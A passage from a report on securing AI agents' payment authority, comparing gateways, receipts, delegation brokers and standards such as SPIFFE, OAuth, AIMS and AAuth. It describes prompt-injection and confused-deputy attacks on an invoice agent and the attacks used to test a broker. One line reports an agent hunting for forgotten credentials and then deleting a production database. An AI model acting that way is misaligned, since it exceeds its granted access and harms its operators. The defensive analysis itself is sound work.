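4. The gateway compares the payment with the grant. It then claims the allowance by marking it as used in a store that all the company's gateways share.
5. The gateway gets a credential for the payment service, confirms that the policy is still current and sends the payment.
6. It records the result. If it can't tell whether the payment happened, it records "Unknown".

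The grant also identifies the particular resource it applies to, so it won't work on a resource that someone creates later under the same name. This prevents a version of the file trick. A sequence number, called a fence, lets the payment service reject a request that arrives after a newer one.

The gateway claims the allowance before it sends the payment, in case it crashes between the two steps. If it paid first, a crash could leave the allowance unused after the money had gone, and the next attempt would pay again. Because it claims first, a crash can instead leave an invoice unpaid with its allowance already used. This error is easier to catch, because the supplier will complain about an unpaid invoice but may not mention a double payment.

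He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim an allowance. They also prove that every request the gateway sends matches a grant, a claim and a later permission to send. Both proofs assume that the control system issues grants correctly, that nobody can restore an older copy of the shared store, and that all requests go through the gateway.

In the main test, clients made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances, with up to 128 clients competing for each one. Exactly 82 attempts succeeded. When 32 identical calls reached the gateway at once, the target changed once. The gateway also refused requests with altered parameters before using up their allowances.

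The tests all ran on one computer against a mock service. In one test with a deliberately permissive policy, a harmful action went through with a valid grant and a valid claim.

He and Yu acknowledge that KedgeFlow doesn't detect when two allowances cover the same piece of business. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice and then a reminder, and the agent requests approval each time. If the control system issues two allowances, the gateway, working correctly, will make two payments. The control system has to detect the duplicate before it issues the second allowance, perhaps by marking the purchase order as soon as it approves the first payment.

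| | EBL-Core | KedgeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| When the permission is used up | In the same atomic step as the effect | Before the gateway sends the request |
| What has to be atomic | The grant and the resource together | The shared record of allowances |
| Main thing it proves | At most one use of each grant takes effect | At most one attempt claims each allowance |
| Target in the tests | Part of the same program | A mock service |

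EBL-Core gives the stronger guarantee, but few companies could meet its requirement when a payment is made at an outside bank. KedgeFlow can work in that case because it leaves the final step to the bank.

### When the reply is lost

He and Yu tested the case of a lost reply by having the mock target make a change and then return an error. The gateway recorded the result as Unknown. When the agent tried again with a new request ID, the gateway refused because the allowance had already been used.

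The gateway's records can show that it never sent a request. Once it has sent one, an error message or a timeout doesn't show whether the target acted on it. The request can also take effect after the gateway has stopped waiting. He and Yu therefore want reliable evidence from the target before anyone authorizes another attempt. A later query can change the status from Unknown to Committed, but it never restores the allowance.

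Without a way to look up past payments, an attempt could remain Unknown indefinitely. A finance clerk can find out what happened by checking the bank statement, but the supplier has to wait in the meantime.

The payment service can make retries safe by recognizing them. The caller attaches an identifier to the payment and uses the same one for every retry. If the service has already processed a payment with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. An operation with this property is called idempotent.

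This works only if the service keeps its records long enough and the caller reuses the identifier. An agent might generate a new identifier for each retry, so letting the gateway choose it is safer. KedgeFlow's gateway adds its own attempt ID to each request, which a suitable payment service could use for this purpose.

KedgeFlow's recovery from crashes is unfinished. He and Yu list five points at which a crash could leave an attempt unresolved, such as after the target has made the change but before the gateway receives the result. They found these points by studying the code, not by crashing the system.

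### Signed receipts

A receipt records what happened so that someone can compare it with the approval. For every action, Errico's AARM specification requires a receipt that links the action to its context, the decision and the outcome. The receipt is tamper-evident, and an investigator can verify it offline. Errico also recommends a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break the chain of hashes.

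If the account number on the receipt differs from the supplier's account number on the approval, the company knows that the wrong payment went out. But it only finds out after the money has been sent, and may not get it back.

A receipt's accuracy also depends on the information it contains about the outcome. Errico distinguishes a tool's output (what it returns) from its effect (what it changes in the outside world). A gateway receives only the output. If a payment tool sent money to the wrong account but returned "paid €4,800 to supplier", the gateway would sign an authentic receipt with a false outcome.

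AARM treats its software, its keys, its policies and the machines it runs on as trusted. It treats tools as only partly trusted because it controls the instructions a tool receives but not what the tool does with them. A receipt signed by the payment service would be better evidence, especially if it included the account credited, the amount and a hash of the approval. The company could compare these automatically and raise an alarm within seconds, but it would still be relying on the payment service to report accurately what it did.

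Payments that never pass through the system leave no receipt. AARM can run as a gateway, but like aiAuthZ, it then misses any tool that bypasses the gateway. It can also monitor an agent from the operating system's kernel, which is much harder to bypass. But the kernel handles file writes and network connections, with no representation of suppliers or invoices. If the connection is encrypted, the monitor can't read the payee's account number.

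To find payments that bypassed the system, the company would have to check its bank statement for payments without receipts. Errico set out to define AARM rather than build it, so there are no measurements of how many mismatches its receipts would catch.

### Trusted hardware and proofs of execution

A signature shows which key signed a receipt, but not which program used the key. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest that remote attestation and trusted execution environments could provide further evidence, but they do not solve the problem.

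A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not supposed to be able to read or change its contents. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the program running there, which an outsider can compare with the hash of the program they expect. If the company's gateway ran in such an environment and kept its signing key there, its receipts would show that the expected program had handled the payment.

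The person checking a receipt then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. They also have to know that the expected program is correct, because a faulty program has a valid hash too. Attestation doesn't show that the program received true information. If the purchasing system reports that a suspended supplier is still approved, an attested gateway will use that answer.

A cryptographic proof of execution doesn't rely on special hardware. Binding Agent ID, for example, proves each step of an agent's program, but the payment service is a different program on someone else's machine and would need to prove its own steps. It could then show that its software had debited €4,800 from the company's account and ordered a transfer to the approved account, but not that the supplier's bank had credited the money.

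Payments on a blockchain are a partial exception, because the ledger entry is the payment. The same program can check the approval and move the funds in one transaction, but a purchase order in the company's own system remains outside that transaction.

### A gateway that checks and sends

If one gateway both checks the payment and sends it, the agent never carries an approval to the payment service and cannot change anything after the check. This simpler design may therefore seem to remove the gap.

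This is an improvement because the gateway sends the request it has just checked, so the agent can't replace the account number after the check. The model also doesn't run between the check and the sending, so the interval is much shorter.

But the gateway's control ends when the request leaves it. Suppose it approves a call to pay Müller GmbH €4,800, and the payment tool looks up Müller's account number in its own address book. If someone has changed that number, the money goes to the wrong account even though the gateway sent exactly what it approved. EBL-Core would prevent this by requiring the action to include the account number before the decision, so the tool doesn't have to look it up, though a faulty tool could still ignore the number.

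The supplier's status can also change just after the gateway sends the payment. As He and Yu point out, a revocation can't recall a request that has already left. The gateway's last check is therefore at Level B unless the payment service does its own check.

The gateway also can't establish that the payment happened exactly once. Its records show that it sent one request, but not whether the network delivered a second copy or whether the payment service paid and then failed to reply. He and Yu distinguish "dispatch", the sending of a request, from "commitment", the moment the target applies the change. The gateway can prove dispatch from its own records, but evidence of commitment has to come from the payment service or the bank.

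## Whether existing standards can be combined to close the gap

Most of the standards covered so far solve one part of the invoice agent's problem. SPIFFE identifies the agent, DPoP ties its token to a key, and Biscuit lets it pass on less authority than it has. A company that wants all three protections has to combine the standards itself, and standards writers disagree about whether the existing standards are enough or agents need a new protocol.

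In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) listed what a system of agents needs, checked which frameworks and standards provide it, and built a small authorization service from the parts. Both work at VotalAI, which benefits if customers believe there is a gap because it sells LLM Shield, a product that controls what companies' agents may do.

### Eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A well-governed system should still keep the agent within the authority that somebody delegated to it. It should also make a stolen credential useless to anyone else and keep a record that links each action to its source of authority. From this they derive eight requirements:

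| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Cryptographic evidence links every agent's authority to a person's grant |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority |
| Tied to holder | A credential works only for the workload that received it |
| Short lifetime | Credentials expire quickly |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically |
| Revocation | News of withdrawn authority promptly reaches the enforcement points |
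| Audit | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a delegation chain |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure makes every access decision, and the model makes none |

They call the last requirement the crux, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply grant it.

The eight requirements do not include request binding or execution binding. A system could meet all eight even if its decision point approved a payment without fixing the payee and nobody checked where the money went.

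### What agent frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, along with the authorization rules of MCP. Their methods differed:

| | Version | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | Ran it with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI | 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None |
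| AutoGen | 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None |
| MCP authorization rules | 2026-07-28 | Read the specification | One fully, five partly |

In the LangGraph test, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls outside the agent's task, and the framework ran them. Using a script makes sense because the test concerns what happens after a model has gone wrong. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen depend on the two researchers' reading of the code.

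The three frameworks leave access control to whoever builds the agent, and none is presented as an authorization system. A developer who adds no access control gets no protection. A company that put a LangGraph agent behind a gateway like Kodathala's would have protections that are not counted in this analysis.

MCP did better because its rules build on OAuth 2.1. Tokens are short-lived, which meets one requirement in full. A client must also name the server each token is for, so the token doesn't work at other servers. Each server checks tokens outside the client's model. But the rules don't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. They are also still changing, and the July revision made six refinements to MCP's use of OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

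Many live servers fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Access to a tool and approval of a call

While Dantuluri and Sundi were working, Mellafe Zuvic separately audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), examined whether these frameworks check each call again, with its actual arguments, before running it.

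According to Dantuluri and Sundi, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none has a default check that tests every call against fixed rules and blocks those that fail. Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a five-stage check that would do this.

That finding is closer to the invoice problem than any of the eight requirements. A developer could withhold the payment tool from an agent that doesn't need to make payments. But the invoice agent needs the tool, and none of these frameworks would compare the payee with the supplier list unless the developer added that check.

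The two analyses agree about LangGraph, the only framework they both cover. Dantuluri and Sundi regard the analyses as corroborating each other, but neither supports the other's results for other frameworks.

### Nine standards, none complete

Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards and token formats against their requirements:

| | Provenance | Attenuation | Tied to holder | Short lifetime | Rotation | Revocation | Audit | Outside the model |
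|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Mutual TLS | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
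| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

No single standard fully meets more than three requirements. SPIFFE and Biscuit together would fully meet six, leaving revocation and audit. None of the nine standards fully provides either of these, so a company that combined all nine would still have only partial revocation and audit.

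Dantuluri and Sundi based their ratings on reading specifications, and they invite scrutiny of individual cells. The MCP row conflicts with their table of frameworks. That table says MCP partly provides rotation and revocation by default and gives it no credit for audit, while this one says MCP can't provide rotation or revocation and gives it partial credit for audit. They also rate three standards as directly providing enforcement outside the model, yet write that none of the nine requires it. Correcting these inconsistencies wouldn't change the main result, because there would still be no standard that meets all eight requirements.

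Even when two standards complement each other, someone still has to specify how they work together, such as how a Biscuit token should refer to a SPIFFE identity. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile (a document that specifies how to use several standards together) for giving a sub-agent a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the parent agent's, is tied to the sub-agent's identity and is checked outside the model.

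### A broker built from the parts

To show that the combination is possible, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorization broker in about 160 lines of Python. A broker here is a service between the agents and their tools. For the invoice chain, it would work like this:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a SPIFFE-style credential.
2. The finance manager logs in, and the broker issues a token that represents her grant to the invoice agent.
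3. When the invoice agent delegates to the payment agent, it exchanges its token at the broker for a new one. The new token is narrower, expires soon and works only for the payment agent.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker. It checks the token, the caller's identity and the restrictions, then adds the delegation chain to a tamper-evident log.
5. If the manager revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token that came from it.

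The tokens use HMAC, as macaroons do, and only the broker has the secret.

For comparison, they built a system that follows what they regard as common practice, in which every agent gets the same broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. They ran four attacks against both systems: misleading an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions through injected text, and taking over a sub-agent. The broker blocked all four. All four succeeded against the comparison system, but that was certain in advance because it had none of the eight protections.

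The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as stripping a restriction or using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guesses have practically no chance of matching a properly computed HMAC, so this mostly shows that the token-checking code has no careless errors. An additional attack succeeded when the attacker could present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi state that the design assumes an attacker cannot do this, so it can only be as strong as the system that identifies workloads.

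Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each token exchange took 5.4 microseconds. These times are too short to include a trip across a network, which a separate broker would add to every tool call. Even with that trip, the delay would probably be short compared with a model call.

### Where 1.5 actions comes from

Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a pair of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with the shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

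Both numbers follow from the set-up. The bearer token permits everything, so its reach equals the size of the environment. The broker enforces the grant, so its reach equals the number of actions in the grant, which averaged 1.5 per task in the simulation. If each task had needed 200 actions, the broker's reach would have been 200.

Dantuluri and Sundi accept that the size of the reduction depends on this ratio, but they put more weight on a sub-agent's reach staying the same as the company adds tools and data. That is an advantage, and the test confirms that the broker's code delivers it. For real work, though, somebody has to write such narrow grants, and the simulation does not include that step.

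A count of actions also doesn't measure harm. The transfer agent's only action might be creating a payment, which is all the attacker needs.

The broker can only test whether an action is inside the grant, so it can't block every confused deputy attack. Dantuluri and Sundi describe such an attack with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker would let the transfer agent pay the attacker, because the payment is inside the grant. Their stated goal is that a hijacked agent can't go beyond the authority it received, so the claim that the broker blocks confused deputies presumably refers only to misuse outside the grant.

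The grant could list the accounts that the agent may pay, which would bring back the supplier list. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives rules from the user's request, and a server can use them to check that a value in a call has a legitimate origin. The invoice agent is a difficult case for this method because the manager asked it to pay invoices, so an account number on an invoice looks legitimate. The rules would have to accept account numbers only from the company's own records.

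Dantuluri and Sundi also haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined or tested it with a live model. They haven't released the code, so nobody else can rerun the tests. LLM Shield is a separate system that uses role-based rules to limit agents and relies on customers' identity providers to rotate and revoke credentials and tie them to their holders. The broker's results therefore provide little evidence of how well LLM Shield works.

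The design suits a single company best, because an outside bank couldn't check the broker's tokens on its own. The demonstration supports the view that existing parts can confine agents inside one organization, where South had already found that OAuth works well.

### NIST and the OpenID Foundation

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that many uses of agents fit the patterns people already use to delegate access to digital tools. It recommends that companies build on the existing standards SPIFFE and OAuth. The post draws on public comments about the agency's earlier concept paper, and most of the problems it describes are old ones: shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access.

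Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that adopting a modern protocol doesn't automatically narrow anyone's access. For that, they point to newer work, including Rich Authorization Requests, transaction tokens and the OpenID Foundation's Authorization API. They also warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may search for forgotten credentials, as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the production database.

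They find consumer uses harder. If a customer gives her password to a shopping agent, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and it has little control over how the agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing authenticators for agents that link to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

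Fisher and Galluzzo also don't think that asking a person for approval will fill the gaps. They compare constant approval requests to attacks that flood a user with login prompts until she accepts one. They promised that their next post would cover principles for durable designs. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy.

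In the OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper, South lists resources for securing today's agents and then turns to unsolved, longer-term questions, such as how to delegate authority to highly autonomous agents and how to manage access at scale. In the foundation's March 2026 reply to NIST, members of its AI identity group describe a mismatch between the detailed answers that agent systems expect from identity infrastructure and what organizations have put in place.

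### AIMS: a map of existing parts

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) try to show how existing standards fit together. They work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Their draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model that defines no new protocol.

AIMS is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below. The bottom layer gives every agent one identifier, such as a SPIFFE ID. The next layers cover credentials, the process for issuing them, authentication and authorization. The upper layers cover monitoring, policy and compliance. The draft fills most layers with existing standards but leaves the choice of policy standard to each organization.

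Kasselman and colleagues require an agent's credentials to have an expiry time and say the language model must never have access to them. They call static API keys an antipattern. For signing web requests, they point to a profile from the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identifying workloads across systems. That profile requires the agent to sign a digest of the request's body, which DPoP leaves out.

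The AIMS draft deliberately excludes the step that matters most for the invoice agent. Each agent receives a mission, usually in ordinary language, that must be translated into specific permissions before the agent asks for access. AIMS leaves this translation to each deployment, which has to turn "Pay this week's invoices" into a rule about approved suppliers and open purchase orders.

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo sums up the thinking behind AIMS: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He also names places where the existing standards don't fit. OpenID has a standard for getting a user's approval on another device, but the client has to start that process. With agents, the protected resource often detects midway that a person needs to approve something. Transaction tokens also don't work across organizations.

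Several new drafts address these gaps. In the transaction challenge from Rosomakho and colleagues, the payment service itself describes the payment that needs approval. Another draft would let a company exchange a transaction token for a grant that another organization accepts. A third, WISE, would notify other systems of events such as a revoked credential, which would help with one of the two requirements that no existing standard fully meets. Lombardo counts these drafts as extensions, but a company that wants the full AIMS stack would have to wait for several of them to mature.

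AIMS has the firmest standing of the agent proposals here. The WIMSE group had adopted it by September 2026, according to Kasselman and colleagues' page in the IETF's document tracker, and it continues there under a new name. Adoption means that the group has taken on the work, but it doesn't make AIMS a standard, and the draft was intended as an informational document.

### Two proposals named AAuth

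Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. One is a new protocol and the other extends OAuth. Flanagan (2026) complains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that the shared name makes the field harder to understand.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, argues that its assumptions don't suit agents. An OAuth client gets a separate identifier from each authorization server, so its identifier at Google isn't valid at GitHub. This worked when a developer could register with every service in advance, but an agent may discover which services it needs in the middle of a task. Hardt regards SPIFFE and WIMSE as good solutions inside one company that don't help an agent reach services elsewhere.

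In his protocol, every running agent has its own key and an identifier under a domain name. Anyone can look up the public keys needed to check it, so the agent doesn't have to register first. It signs every request, and there are no bearer tokens. The simplest mode ends there, with the service deciding what to allow based on which agent is calling. Other modes add a person server, a service that the user chooses to represent her. With one, an invoice payment could go like this:

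1. The agent proposes a mission, such as paying this week's supplier invoices. The finance manager approves it through her person server.
2. The agent sends a signed request to the payment service, which returns a token describing the access it requires.
3. The agent takes that token to the person server and explains why it needs access.
4. The person server compares the request with the mission and with a log of the agent's earlier requests. It may consult the manager, who can question the agent before she answers.
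5. If the answer is yes, the person server issues a token that confirms her identity and her consent to a scope.
6. The agent signs the payment request and sends it with the new token. The payment service then applies its own policy.

This would have let Alice ask, before approving the picnic booking, which park the assistant had chosen. It also gives one server a record of the whole task, which GitHub lacked in the leak of private code.

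The approval is still too general to stop the invoice attack. The manager consents to a scope, and the token carries only a reference to the mission, so the payment service can't read what she approved. Hardt intends missions for decisions that fixed rules can't capture, and he allows an AI to make those decisions. But the misled agent writes its own explanation, which could repeat the attacker's claim that a supplier has changed banks. An AI that judged requests by such explanations could be misled in the same way.

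*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of users who talk to an agent by phone or text message and can't go through a login page. A slide deck on the proposal, *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, calls this the "truck driver problem." The agent asks for personal details in conversation and exchanges them for an access token with limited scopes. According to the deck, the token would replace the powerful service accounts that such agents would otherwise need.

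A model that makes up an account number could gain access to another customer's data. A main goal for Rosenberg and White is to prevent hallucinations from causing that kind of impersonation. A second goal in the slides is to let a long-running agent choose a scope from plain-language descriptions and have the authorization server contact a person for approval.

| | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth |
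|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Arranges existing standards | New protocol | OAuth 2.1 extension |
| Identity binding | Yes, through credentials tied to a key | Yes, with a key for each running agent | Not a stated goal; it establishes which user is calling |
| Request binding | The agent's signature can cover the body; approval of one exact request needs a separate draft | The agent signs each request, but approvals cover a scope or mission | Not a stated goal |
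| Execution binding | Monitoring only | Audit records only | Not a stated goal |
| Standing in late 2026 | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group | Individual IETF draft; input to OpenID Foundation work | Individual IETF draft, expired in April 2026 |

Hardt's draft had reached revision 10 by August 2026, but Hardt still listed its working group as "TBD". Flanagan reports that the draft has since become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which falls short of adoption by the foundation.

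### For and against a new protocol

The case for a new protocol is strongest when two organizations deal with each other for the first time, like the manufacturer and the supplier in Chen and colleagues' example. Hardt's AAuth would let the supplier look up the keys under the domain of the manufacturer's agent and verify the request immediately. The Workload Authorization Grant would first require an administrator to set up the supplier's service to trust the agent's platform.

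With a verified signature, the supplier could tell which agent is calling, but not whether the agent is allowed to order €50,000 of steel. A new protocol therefore solves the problem of identifying the agent but leaves the harder problem of establishing its authority.

McGuinness's *Mission Architecture on AAuth* supports Hardt's approach on different grounds. It argues that AAuth is a better base than OAuth for agent authorization, but that the early proposal lacked a lasting record of the task a user had approved. In a follow-up, *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness withdraws that objection because Hardt had added missions. OAuth could gain a similar record through an extension, so this argument is about which design would be cleaner.

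Kasselman and colleagues warn that inventing protocols separately produces incompatible systems and repeats work others did years ago. In slides for an IETF meeting, they describe a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and propose filling only the specific gaps in existing ones. The MCP measurements support this view. Although OAuth 2.0 has been a standard since 2012, with mature software and long experience of its failures, every OAuth server in that test had a flaw. Developers who get a familiar protocol wrong would probably do no better with a new one that has fewer tools and that fewer people understand.

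Hardt responds that a service could adopt his protocol gradually, checking signatures first and adding the other parts later, without waiting for anyone else. He also reuses much existing work, including HTTP Message Signatures, a common token format and OpenID Connect's names for scopes. Meanwhile, the AIMS side is writing new drafts, so the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. They mainly disagree about whether an agent's identity and mission should fit into OAuth or have a protocol built around them.

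The standards groups haven't settled this. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group met several times in September and October 2026 to discuss whether some of its old assumptions still hold, and that identifying agents then came up repeatedly at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. That meeting included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority, which is relevant to audit, the other requirement that none of the nine standards fully meets.
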